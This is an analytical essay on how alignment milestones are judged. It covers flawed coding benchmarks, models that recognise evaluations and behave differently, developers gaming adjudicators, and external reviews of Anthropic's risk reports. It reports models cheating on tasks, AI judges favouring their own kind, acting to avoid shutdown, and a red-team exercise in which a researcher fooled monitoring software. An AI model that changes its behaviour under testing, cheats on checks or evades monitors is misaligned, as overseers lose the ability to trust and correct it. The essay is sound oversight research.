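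One remedy is to compare the same model with and without the new safety method. Ren and colleagues doubt that informal norms like this last, because later researchers have tended to drop them once a benchmark became popular. But a funder can write the comparison into the grant instead of relying on a norm. This works for milestones about methods, though it doesn't help a regulator who has to approve one finished model.

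### A fixed test and a maintainer's judgement

Programming gives the clearest comparison of a rule and a standard applied to the same work. Coding ability is different from alignment, but the tests failed in ways that are relevant to both.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model reads a description of the fault and writes a fix, and it succeeds if the fixed program passes tests that the model has not seen. To build the set in 2024, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 earlier problems and discarded the flawed ones. "Solve 90% of SWE-bench Verified" would have looked like an unusually good rule, because it was objective, easy to apply and more carefully checked than most.

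OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified eighteen months later. According to its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers re-examined 138 problems that one of the company's models had often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one case, the tests called a function by a name that appeared nowhere in the description, so a correct fix that used any other name would fail. In another, the tests checked for three faults, but the description mentioned only one.

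OpenAI chose the 138 problems because they looked difficult, so the share of faulty problems in the whole set is lower. Still, at least 82 of the 500 were faulty, or about 16%. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the faulty ones would have scored at most about 84%.

The problems and their solutions were also on the public internet, and all the leading models OpenAI examined could reproduce some of them, sometimes word for word. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. A 95% milestone would therefore have been nearly impossible for a good programmer who had never seen the answers, but easier for a model that had. This could have happened without the developer intending it, since training on public code was enough.

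The tests also accepted flawed work. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers, who decide which changes go into a software project, reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Some had poor style, some broke other code, and some didn't solve the problem.

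The maintainers' judgments were noisy, so their disagreement with the rule doesn't by itself show that the rule was wrong. METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before, and they approved only 68% of these. They thought the average one was about 90% of the way to being acceptable, so most of their objections were probably about finishing touches. But a milestone is either met or not met, so a developer with a good submission could lose its payment about one time in three. METR adjusted its results for this noise. It also notes that the models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would normally revise the work after review.

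Cognition, a company that makes coding agents, has tried to get the maintainers' judgement without the noise. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks designed to test whether a maintainer would accept a code change. Maintainers wrote the tasks for their own projects and listed what they would insist on, including readable code and no unnecessary changes. A later version also combines hidden tests with criteria written by maintainers, according to *FrontierCode 1.1*, a summary of the benchmark by the research group Epoch AI.

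FrontierCode is mostly a rule in Kaplow's sense, though it sounds like a standard, because the maintainers decide what counts before any model attempts the task. A language model still judges some criteria, such as code quality, afterward. Turning a standard into a rule took Cognition a lot of work. Each task took its author more than 40 hours, or over 6,000 hours for the set, not counting the company's own reviews. According to Cognition's analysis, FrontierCode wrongly accepts bad solutions 81% less often than SWE-Bench Pro, another successor to the original benchmark.

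Part of that effort went into a procedure that anyone drafting an alignment milestone could copy. Each task's author first tests for under-inclusion by playing a lazy or hostile programmer and trying to pass with a deliberately wrong solution. The author then tests for over-inclusion by writing a valid but unusual solution and checking that it doesn't fail. Both tests are possible because the maintainers can recognize good code, and it is less clear who could make the equivalent judgment in alignment.

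### When the model can recognise the test

A model that recognises a test of honesty may behave well only while the test lasts. This ability to recognise tests, called evaluation awareness, can make a result misleading even when the developer has not been dishonest. It does not affect the result of a programming test unless the model uses it to cheat.

In 2025, Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well models recognize tests. They showed nine leading models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. They scored the answers by AUROC, which is roughly the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The best model scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts in which an AI carried out a task with tools.

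*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with twelve newer models and 746 transcripts. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones. The paper also found that questions that bring out awareness in one model may work badly on another. All the models tended to judge that transcripts written by Claude models came from real use, so the choice of transcripts can change which model looks most aware.

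These figures show what models can notice when asked directly. Li and colleagues treat this as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, provided that it answers honestly, which nobody has checked. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) examined 37 open models and found that how well a model detects tests can differ substantially from how much it changes its behaviour in response.

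Anthropic's findings on Claude Opus 4.6 are similarly mixed. The system card, which reports Anthropic's tests of the model, says that explicit reasoning about being tested moderately affected the model's behaviour, mainly its willingness to go along with harmful requests. Anthropic did not think this had stopped it from learning about important problems. However, its risk report on the same model says the biggest challenge for its alignment assessments is that a model may recognise tests and act differently in them. Tests could also overstate bad behaviour, because a model that thinks it is in a simulation may behave worse than it would if its actions had consequences.

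A regulator might respond with another rule, for example that a model must mention being tested in fewer than 5% of transcripts. This would be a bad milestone, because a developer could meet it by training its model to stop mentioning tests, and would then lose a useful warning. The model might still recognize tests. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2*, a commentary, quotes Anthropic's report that Opus 4.6 did better than its predecessor on a measure of spoken awareness but, according to further analysis, can often tell tests from real use without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) supports the general point, finding that in all six models it studied, a simple statistical classifier could separate test prompts from real ones by reading the model's internal activity.

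The same paper mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a leading model because the model so often said it was being tested. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critical essay on Opus 4.6, names the evaluator as Apollo Research and criticizes Anthropic for treating the episode as a footnote. The developer would have met a milestone worded "no outside evaluator found dangerous deception" but failed one worded "an outside evaluator examined the model and was satisfied".

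Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, is more optimistic about the present but worries about what comes next. In *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026), he describes automated auditing, in which one AI tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the result. He considers it very imperfect but the best available measure of alignment, and Anthropic's models improved a lot on it during 2025.

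Leike thinks evaluation awareness explains only a small part of that improvement. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic removed some training data that had made the model much more aware of tests. Its results then improved, whereas they should have worsened if the model had been behaving well only because it noticed the tests. This is decent evidence, though removing the data may have changed the model in other ways.

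He worries about models whose work people can no longer follow. Improving such a model would be like "hill-climbing on an eval that you can't look at and don't fully trust". To hill-climb is to make small changes and keep those that raise the score. Now, researchers can read the transcripts behind a score and notice when a model has improved for the wrong reason. Without that check, they would have only the score, which would become less reliable as they optimized for it (Goodhart's law).

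A weaker version of the problem exists already. Leike reports that Anthropic made training material aimed at one kind of misbehaviour, acting against the people in charge to avoid being shut down or replaced, and that the rate of this misbehaviour in tests then fell to essentially zero. This may be a real success, but Anthropic's risk report says that a test predicts behaviour in new situations less well if it closely resembles the training, so a zero obtained this way is weaker evidence than a zero on an unrelated test. Basing the milestone on the training material instead of the model wouldn't be safe either, because training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

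### How people game a standard

A standard may not set a pass mark, but anyone claiming to have met the milestone must still convince an adjudicator. The simplest way to do this dishonestly is to select which evidence the adjudicator sees.

Suppose an unsafe model has a one-in-five chance of looking good on each test, and the tests are independent. If a rule names three tests in advance, the model has a 0.8% chance of passing all of them. If the developer can instead run ten tests and submit the best three, it has about a 32% chance of having three good results to show, and nothing it submits would be false. The adjudicator could prevent this by asking for a list of every test the developer ran, but would then have to find out whether the list was complete.

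Developers and researchers can also choose how to describe their work. Ren and colleagues write that researchers have an incentive to present ordinary capability work as safety work when they apply for grants, and that companies do something similar in public, especially under pressure. They add that people tend to accept research by a well-known safety team as safety research without asking whether it is. This is a weakness of standards in particular, because a grant committee might favor a famous group over an unknown one for the same work, while an automatic test gives both the same score.

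Persuasive argument is harder to guard against, because a standard is supposed to respond to argument. Anthropic's decision about whether Opus 4.6 could do the work of an AI researcher is an example, although it concerned a capability threshold and not an alignment milestone. In one test, the model made a program run 427 times faster, well above the test's threshold of 100 times and above the 300 times that Anthropic associated with about 40 hours of expert work. According to *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, the company's conclusion then rested mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff and on their general impressions. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, another commentary, objects that if a model passes every test for some property, evaluators should either presume that it has the property or admit that they needed better tests.

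Anthropic may have been right. The tests had stopped distinguishing between models, and staff who used the model every day probably knew things about it that the tests did not capture. But a company would have said this whether it was acting in good faith or looking for an excuse. A standard that lets people drop a test because it has become uninformative also lets them drop one because they dislike the result.

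Reviewers can be too friendly without being corrupt, and this may be true even of AI reviewers. That matters now because Anthropic uses Claude models to judge other Claude models in its audits. To check for favouritism, Anthropic asked several Claude models to score transcripts for safety from 0 to 10, telling them in some cases that Claude had written the transcript and in others that a different company's model had. A model that was not among the reviewers had written all of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave noticeably more lenient scores to transcripts they were told Claude had written. For Opus 4.5, which judged the audits of Opus 4.6, and for Opus 4.6 itself, the difference was less than 0.2 points.

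That result is fairly reassuring about the judge Anthropic used. But the experiment varied only the label on the transcripts, so it does not show whether a model would recognise and favour its own style without a label. It also tested only for favouritism, and two similar models might share a blind spot without either favouring the other.

A developer may be able to choose among human reviewers. If each of five independent reviewers would approve a bad safety case one time in ten, a developer that can approach all five and publish the best verdict will get an approval 41% of the time. A funder or regulator can avoid this by appointing the reviewer itself, though a reviewer's independence also depends on who pays and who controls access to the model.

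The crudest way to game a milestone is to put pressure on the adjudicator, which often requires no threat. An employee who reviews a model a week before its announced launch knows the consequences of a negative verdict, as does a regulator whose government wants its national companies to stay ahead. A rule gives adjudicators some protection, because they can say that the model failed and the decision is not theirs. Under a standard, they have to defend a personal judgement against people who have more staff and know the model better.

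### Which kind of gaming is easier to catch?

Gaming a rule usually leaves evidence that outsiders can find. If the test is public, anyone can study it, run it again or compare it with a better one, as METR did. But finding the evidence can take a long time. OpenAI discovered the extent of the flaws in its benchmark only after progress on it had slowed and people began to wonder why. If permission to release models had depended on that benchmark, regulators would have relied on it for a year and a half.

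A gamed standard may leave very little evidence. Nobody outside the company sees the seven tests that it ran and did not submit, and a weak argument that convinced a reviewer looks much like a strong one until somebody with the same expertise and access goes through it again. In the dispute about Opus 4.6, critics could object to Anthropic's judgement because they could compare it with a threshold of 100 and a result of 427. Even when a threshold doesn't settle the decision, outsiders can see where the company departed from it and has to give reasons.

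Once a developer finds a weakness in a rule, it can use the same trick on every later model, and its competitors can copy it. To game a standard, it has to persuade someone each time. As argued earlier, rules take less work overall when people use them often, but frequent use also makes them more rewarding to game. A gamed rule might let through a whole generation of unsafe models, because the same trick works for every developer, while different adjudicators applying a standard would probably make different mistakes. Standards lose this advantage if one adjudicator handles every case, or if all the adjudicators use the same AI model to read the evidence.

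A standard resists gaming better than a rule when a test is badly chosen or its answers have leaked, because an adjudicator can notice the problem and ignore the score. Evaluation awareness affects both forms. If the model can recognise the tests, an adjudicator who relies on their results is no more reliable than a pass mark. A standard helps here only if the adjudicator can demand other evidence, such as records of what the model does in real use. A standard is weaker than a rule against selective evidence and pressure. This is a serious weakness because developers control most of the evidence about their own models, and an adjudicator who can only read what the developer submits may well do worse than a mediocre test.

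### Do hidden or changing tests rescue rules?

A supporter of rules could reply that this is an argument against bad rules. If developers train on a published test, the regulator can keep the test secret or replace it every year.

Secrecy helps against leaks, which is why Cognition keeps FrontierCode's tasks private, and OpenAI now favours tests that experts write privately. But secrecy doesn't fix a test that measures the wrong thing, and it makes the errors harder to find. SWE-bench Verified was open to inspection, and OpenAI's engineers still needed a large effort to establish that so many of its tests were unfair. A developer that failed a secret test would have no way to tell whether its model or the test was at fault.

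Secrecy also removes much of what makes a rule attractive. A hidden test is still a rule by Kaplow's definition, because its content is fixed in advance. But developers can't look it up and have to guess what scores well, as they would under a standard. Outsiders can't check the result either, so everyone has to trust whoever holds the test. Repeated use also makes the test less secret, because a developer that can submit many versions of a model and see each score will gradually learn what scores well without seeing the questions.

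Changing the test avoids some of these problems. Anthropic generates many of its test scenarios afresh for each run and adapts them when a model does something surprising, so there is no fixed list of answers to learn. But it is hard to make sure that each new test is good. When OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. In eight months, leading models went from solving 23.3% of the replacement's public tasks to 80.3%. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. Most of the faults were familiar, including tests that required details the task description never mentioned.

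A regulator that changed its test every year would have to pay for this kind of checking every year, which is expensive for the same reason that a short-lived rule is. It would also have to decide, after seeing how current models perform, whether 80% on the new test was as demanding as 90% on the old one, and a developer waiting for approval would want to influence that decision. The pass mark would still be a number, but the regulator would be setting it much as it would apply a standard.

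Neither remedy does much about evaluation awareness, because a model can notice that a situation looks artificial even if it has never seen the test before. Li and colleagues found that three leading models gave an average probability above 0.83 that transcripts from a range of benchmarks came from tests. Making the tests more like real use might help. When testing Opus 4.6, Anthropic used its staff's real instructions and tools in many scenarios, based others on tasks that staff had given the model, and discarded simulated messages that looked unrealistic. It also ran its most important tests both normally and while suppressing the internal signals that seemed to represent the model's belief that it was being tested.

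These methods seem worth requiring but would be hard to reduce to a pass mark. A test that is realistic to one model may be obviously fake to the next. Anthropic still reported "concerning hints related to evaluation awareness" in the later Claude Opus 4.8, which did better than its predecessor on most alignment measures. A rule could require a developer to run its tests with and without suppression and publish both results, but someone who understood what the suppression had done would still have to judge whether the results were close enough.

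## Who decides whether a milestone has been met, and at what cost?

The person who makes such a judgement might work for the developer, sit on its board, or come from an auditing firm, a government agency, a court or a panel of experts. Another AI model could also do it. These adjudicators differ in what they know, what they can see and how freely they can give an unwelcome answer. The ratings below are rough:

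| Adjudicator | Expertise | Access | Independence | Speed | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | High | Full | None | Days | Low |
| Board or trust | Mixed | Whatever staff show it | Partial | Weeks | Low |
| Paid auditor | High but narrow | Set by contract | Depends on who appoints and pays | Weeks or months | Moderate |
| Government evaluator | Depends on hiring | Set by agreement or law | From the company, less so from politics | Months | Moderate |
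| Court | Low without witnesses | Can compel evidence | High | Years | High |
| Expert panel | Broad | Set by agreement | Depends on selection | Months | Moderate |
| AI judge | Uneven | Whatever people give it | Weak if the developer built it | Hours | Very low |

The developer knows the most about its own models, but it also has the least reason to decide that a milestone has not been met. Anthropic's safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), gives the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. They then report their decision to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors. Approval from those two bodies is needed only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose risks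 anyway.

An outside reviewer is more independent but may know only part of the subject. Anthropic has argued that AI will automate AI research before other dangerous kinds of research, so automated AI research can serve as an early warning for the others. METR thought this was probably right but did not investigate it deeply, because it lacked expertise in areas such as biological weapons and cybersecurity. A panel could have expertise in more areas. Anthropic's policy allows something similar, since different reviewers can take different sections of a report, but then perhaps nobody outside the company judges the whole report.

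Courts can force a company to hand over documents, which few other adjudicators can do. But they usually act after something has gone wrong, so they are better suited to a dispute over whether a funder owes a payment than to a decision about whether to release a model next month.

AI judges can assess both transcripts and written arguments. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report includes a section in which Claude reviews the company's assessment of misalignment risk. In his commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi found that Claude's review included one of his own concerns, that Anthropic might be improving its scores on the tests it knows it will use. So a developer's own model can criticise the developer, at least when asked to. METR has recommended that Anthropic use models from several companies or of several kinds for important reviews and have people check the results, since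 a single model might miss something or collude with the model under review.

### How to judge a safety case

A safety case starts with a claim, breaks it into smaller claims that together support it, and offers evidence for each. Someone then challenges the case, and someone makes a decision. A good example is METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the organisations that use it.

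Anthropic's main claim was that the risk of the model contributing to a catastrophe in this way was "very low but not negligible". It supported this with four general claims:

- Its training methods were unlikely to produce a model with dangerous goals.
- Its tests had found no sign of such goals.
- The model was very unlikely to be able to hide them from those tests.
- The model's abilities were too limited for it to do much harm while people were monitoring it.

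Anthropic also examined eight routes to catastrophe, such as planting weaknesses in code or corrupting later models' training data, and argued that each added little risk. The evidence included simulated scenarios, monitoring of real use and the survey of 16 employees.

METR asked more than two dozen questions and sorted its objections by severity. A minor issue was very unlikely to change the main conclusion, a significant issue left real doubt about some claim, and a critical issue would have led METR to reject the conclusion. METR separately rated whether Anthropic had presented its evidence clearly, whether the reasoning was sound, and whether METR agreed with the claim. These ratings can differ, for example when a true claim rests on a poor argument.

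The third claim was the least well supported. METR expected the model to recognise many of the simulated scenarios as artificial, and METR also knew of misbehaviour that Anthropic had not caught in its assessment. On one set of long programming tasks, for example, METR had seen the model cheat in more than 10% of its attempts. METR ended up uncertain whether the model could hide dangerous goals.

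METR also objected, though it rated the problem as minor, that Anthropic never specified how often or in what way a model would have to misbehave before the misbehavior counted as evidence of dangerous goals. The same omission would be a serious flaw in a milestone, because a developer could always claim success if no test result counted as failure.

Anthropic then revised its report, which removed two significant and six minor objections. METR dropped or softened several others after private explanations from the company. That probably made the review more accurate, but readers have to take METR's word for it.

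METR ultimately agreed with the main claim. This is consistent with its doubts about the third claim, because a model that could hide its goals might still be unable to act on them. But METR wrote that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. A regulator deciding before release would not have had that evidence and might reasonably have disagreed.

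### How long it takes and what it costs

METR spent three weeks reviewing the sabotage report, from 11 February to 4 March 2026. A small team then spent more than seven weeks, from 6 March to 27 April, reviewing the section of Anthropic's February Risk Report about automated research. By the time it finished, Anthropic had a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, and neither the section nor the review applied to it.

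If four people had worked full time on the longer review at $1,500 a day each, their labour would have cost about $220,000. The team size and daily rate are guesses, but they suggest that a review of documents can cost well under the $1 million per judgement in the earlier worked example.

More thorough approval is far more expensive. In its 2025 financial year, the US Food and Drug Administration charged about $4.3 million for a new-drug application with clinical data. It aims to decide on a standard application for a new drug within ten months of accepting it. The US nuclear regulator took about three and a half years, from March 2017 to August 2020, to complete its technical review of a small reactor designed by NuScale. NuScale said it spent over $500 million preparing the application.

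Some of NuScale's money paid for engineering it would have needed anyway, but these cases still suggest that the applicant's costs can be far larger than the adjudicator's. A regulator that counted only its own staff costs would therefore badly underestimate the cost of a standard. The cases also suggest that the timetable would be difficult to copy for AI, because a leading model may be two or three generations old after ten months.

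### External review under Anthropic's policy

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since July 2026, requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Anthropic must get at least one full external review of a report if it covers a "highly capable" model and the public version is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. A report is significantly redacted if the Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust judges that it leaves out too much for an outside reader to meaningfully decide whether to agree with it. The Trust can also ask for a review at any time, a power it gained in April, according to Anthropic's log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026).

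Reviewers must have significant experience of testing models for dangerous abilities and tendencies, and should know how such tests can mislead. They also need a reason to be candid. A team whose income and reputation depend entirely on AI companies continuing to hire it would not qualify. Neither the reviewing organisation, nor the individual reviewers, nor anyone above them in the organisation may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and none of these people may have a family member, romantic partner or housemate there. Anthropic consults its board on the choice of reviewer, and the Trust must approve the choice.

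Anthropic sends the report to the reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, with only the redactions the law requires. It asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. They assess the evidence, the reasoning and the redactions, say where they disagree and recommend ways to reduce risk. They can publish anything except confidential information.

Reviewers have influence but no veto. The chief executive approves the report before the reviewers' 30 days begin, so a critical review may arrive after the company has acted. Anthropic says it will try to move the review earlier. The 30 days may also be too short, since METR needed 52 days for one section.

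About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside check of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The checker might ask whether reviewers received the report on time or whether the company disclosed each redaction, but would not ask whether the conclusions about risk were correct. Such a check can find lapses like the one in an earlier self-assessment by Anthropic, which reported that the company had completed one round of tests three days late. Questions about procedure suit a rule, but a company could follow every procedure and still badly misjudge the risks of its models.

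A larger weakness is that review becomes compulsory only after Anthropic has decided that a model has crossed the threshold. That decision is the kind on which an outside opinion would be most useful.

### What reviewers said about the 2026 Risk Reports

Anthropic's February Risk Report rated the risk from automated research as very low and described Opus 4.6 as far from able to automate the necessary work. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agreed about the risk but found the report's evidence inadequate. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the report. It agreed partly because of its own tests and partly because months of public use had produced no credible account of the model automating an important field of research.

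Many of METR's objections concerned the staff survey. On the main question, the most reassuring answer employees could choose was a less than 50% chance of the model replacing an entry-level researcher within three months. Five of the 16 employees at first gave less reassuring answers, and Anthropic followed up with them individually. One of the five never directly answered the question, but Anthropic counted that person as a no. METR expected the company to correct this.

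METR also pointed out that AI could greatly speed up research without automating all of it. People might still choose the direction while models did the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results. That objection became more important later in the year.

The August Risk Report did not trigger a compulsory review, and according to thezvi the Trust had not asked for one. METR reviewed two sections anyway. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed this review, as it could METR's spring reviews, but it made no redactions.

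The review of the automated research section was more intensive. METR published it on 5 November with its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which it had extensive access to private data. METR thought the models covered by the August report might already have crossed the early-warning threshold. Part of that threshold concerns speed, and Anthropic counts that part as met if it observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because of automation. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported METR's finding that Anthropic was developing AI twice as quickly as in the previous year.

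People who read the same evidence interpreted it differently. Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 6 November, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded that the company seemed to have crossed it already. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment and was writing in a personal capacity. On 10 November, according to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

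The next Risk Report may still not need an external review. The policy requires one when a report covers a model that crosses the threshold. Zinner notes that Anthropic, in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, says it does not think that model has met the threshold, but is uncertain. Both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's research as a whole. But a reader could argue that a threshold defined by the pace of progress cannot sensibly apply to one model at a time. Under the policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer would decide that question.

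### Two kinds of mistake

An adjudicator can grant a milestone that the developer has not met, or refuse one that it has. If the milestone is permission to release a model, the first mistake may put a dangerous model into use. The second delays a safe one, so the developer loses money and its customers go without whatever good the model would have done.

How sure the adjudicator should be depends on how harmful each mistake is. Let p be the probability that the model is safe enough, G the harm from wrongly granting permission and R the harm from wrongly refusing it. The expected harm from granting is (1 − p)G, and the expected harm from refusing is pR. Granting is better when p is greater than G / (G + R). With some invented figures:

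| Harm from wrongly granting | Harm from wrongly refusing | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $50 million | 50% |
| $1 billion | $50 million | 95.2% |
| $100 billion | $50 million | 99.95% |
| $100 billion | $5 billion | 95.2% |

The burden of proof depends only on the ratio of the harms, so a developer that wants a lighter burden can argue that refusal is very harmful, for example because a less careful competitor would take the lead. Anthropic's policy includes this kind of argument against pausing unilaterally. The argument may be correct, but the developer has an obvious interest in making it, so somebody else should estimate R.

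Suppose an adjudicator starts out 80% confident that a model is safe (odds of four to one). The $1 billion case requires odds of twenty to one, so the evidence must be five times as likely to come from a safe model as from an unsafe one. Passing a test is just strong enough evidence if every safe model passes it and one in five unsafe models does. The case in the third row requires odds of two thousand to one, so the evidence must be 500 times as likely to come from a safe model. Passing four such tests would be enough if the tests were independent, because their combined strength would be 5⁴, or 625. But if an unsafe model passes because it recognises tests, it will probably pass all four, and the last three add very little evidence.

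Anthropic's staff survey would not have provided nearly enough confidence that the model was unable to replace an entry-level researcher. Even if every employee had chosen the most reassuring answer, and was right, the chance that the model could do so might still have been 49%. That would be low enough only if wrongly concluding that the model could not replace a researcher were about as harmful as wrongly concluding that it could.

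For many grants, the two harms are closer in size. A foundation that wrongly pays out $1 million loses that money, while one that wrongly refuses may force a good research group to lay off staff. An adjudicator who demanded 95% confidence for such a grant would wrongly refuse too often. Refusals also do less harm when the applicant can return with better evidence, so a funder or regulator can lower R by allowing quick resubmissions.

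The burden of proof also determines who loses when the evidence is missing or unclear. If a regulator has to prove that a model is unsafe, a developer that holds most of the evidence benefits from not disclosing it, but if the developer has to prove that the model is safe, gaps in the evidence count against the developer.

Anthropic has handled uncertainty about whether a model has crossed a threshold in different ways. In February 2026 it said that it was becoming difficult to rule out that a model had crossed an earlier version of its research threshold, and that doing so required more subjective judgements than it would like. It did not think Opus 4.6 had crossed that threshold, but it wrote the sabotage report anyway, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Uncertainty therefore led to more scrutiny. By contrast, the current trigger for external review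 leaves the review optional when it is uncertain whether a model has crossed the threshold.

### Can precedent turn a standard into a rule?

A standard can become more like a rule as adjudicators decide cases and explain their reasons, as with the heating in a "habitable" apartment. This has started to happen with the reviews of Anthropic's reports, though mostly on questions of procedure. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed the company's redactions on four criteria: their scope, their stated reasons, the balance between secrecy and public interest, and whether they affected any disagreement. METR used the same criteria in spring 2026, and they are now in Anthropic's policy.

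METR's review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report also hints at precedent on substance. METR cited the 2025 report much as a lawyer cites an earlier case, objecting that Anthropic had left out that report's stated assumption that no other major AI developer was using Claude at scale with weaker safeguards. When Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was similar enough to Opus 4.5 to share its good alignment, METR declined to rely on that precedent because the changes between the two models might be too large.

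Five METR reviews between October 2025 and November 2026 are still very few, especially since they all concern one company. In ordinary law, many judges decide many disputes, and a mistaken decision can lose influence as other judges disagree with it. Here, one reviewer's habits could become the norm before anyone has tested them. Anthropic also redefined its research threshold in April and July 2026, so a decision under the February wording may not settle a case under the current one.

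Confidentiality makes this worse, because a precedent is useful only if other people can see which facts mattered. In the November assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and a table of which important evidence it could and could not discuss. But without the redacted evidence, a second reviewer cannot compare a new model with the one METR assessed, and another developer cannot learn what it would need to show.

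A regulator could reduce this problem by publishing short rulings on single questions, without company names or technical secrets. For example, it could announce that it will disregard any staff survey whose lowest answer is "less than 50%". METR has recommended adding an option such as "less than 1%". After a few such rulings, the requirement for a good survey would effectively become a rule.

### Evaluators inside the company

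An outside reviewer who works from documents can judge only what the developer chose to write down. In 2026, this limitation led to experiments and proposals that put evaluators inside AI companies. The SAFE AI Act, the discussion draft described by Hashim and colleagues, would place government evaluators there by law.

METR has tried a temporary version. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. One METR researcher spent several weeks working at Anthropic with access to its internal systems, as METR (2026) describes in a progress report. The researcher played the part of a misbehaving AI model and disabled or fooled the software that monitors for such behaviour with only modest effort. However, the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also had access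 to the researcher's notes and brainstorming, so METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to get past them.

A document review probably wouldn't have produced either half of that result. Anthropic could have truthfully written that it had monitors, and a reviewer could have asked how often they worked, but answering that question required someone to attack the monitors.

The cost need not be prohibitive. If a government placed three evaluators in each of the twelve companies with frontier safety policies, at $400,000 a year per person, it would spend $14.4 million a year. If those companies sought approval for 24 models a year between them, that would be $600,000 per model, not including computing power and support for the evaluators.

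Embedded evaluators might also become too friendly with the people they work beside, or hope to be hired by them. Anthropic's conflict-of-interest rules cover existing relationships and financial interests, but it is harder to write a rule about friendships that form on site. Rotating evaluators between companies would help, though some of what they had learned would be lost. The company can also end a voluntary arrangement when the findings become inconvenient, which a law could prevent.

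Giving evaluators more access can also leave the public with less of the evidence. Anthropic redacted nothing from the lightweight review in October, which drew only on Anthropic's own report, but it redacted most of the best evidence from the high-access assessment in November. An embedded evaluator would see even more that a company could reasonably call secret. This may be acceptable if the evaluator reports to a regulator with the power to refuse permission, since the regulator then has the evidence it needs. But if the evaluator can only publish an opinion, outsiders must rely mostly on the evaluator's reputation.

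## What happens to a milestone when research overtakes it?

Anyone who writes a milestone has to guess how people will test AI models by the time it matters. Anthropic has made such guesses since September 2023, when it published the first frontier safety policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy. It had revised the policy eight times by July 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) ends with a log of these changes and the company's reasons for most of them, so outsiders can see which parts lasted.

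Most of the policy deals with capability thresholds, but alignment affects what happens after a model crosses one. At the higher thresholds, for example, the policy has called for evidence that the model will not pursue dangerous goals of its own.

### From fixed tests to a "strong argument"

The 2023 version contained many rules. Anthropic defined a ladder of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), matched each level of capability with required safeguards, and promised to pause if a model reached the next level before the safeguards were ready. Testers had to use 1% of compute for elicitation (drawing out a model's best performance), and the tests had to leave a "6× buffer".

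The buffer was measured in effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in how efficiently developers use it. Tests were supposed to give warning while a model was still a sixfold increase short of the dangerous level. Anthropic retested after every fourfold increase, so a model that had only just passed could grow fourfold before the next test and still be a 1.5-fold increase (6 / 4) short of that level.

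The idea was sensible but hard to carry out. In a review of its first year, Anthropic reported that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer, and that it could not confidently predict one with its techniques. It had also replaced some placeholder tasks with ones it considered better, though the policy could be read as requiring an amendment first. Some tests had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting a model try several times and keeping the best answer.

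The lessons of these lapses differ. Nobody could follow the buffer rule, and a strict reading of the rule about tasks would have delayed a better test. But Anthropic could have used the missing elicitation techniques at any time. In that case the written requirement was useful because it meant the company had to report ordinary sloppiness.

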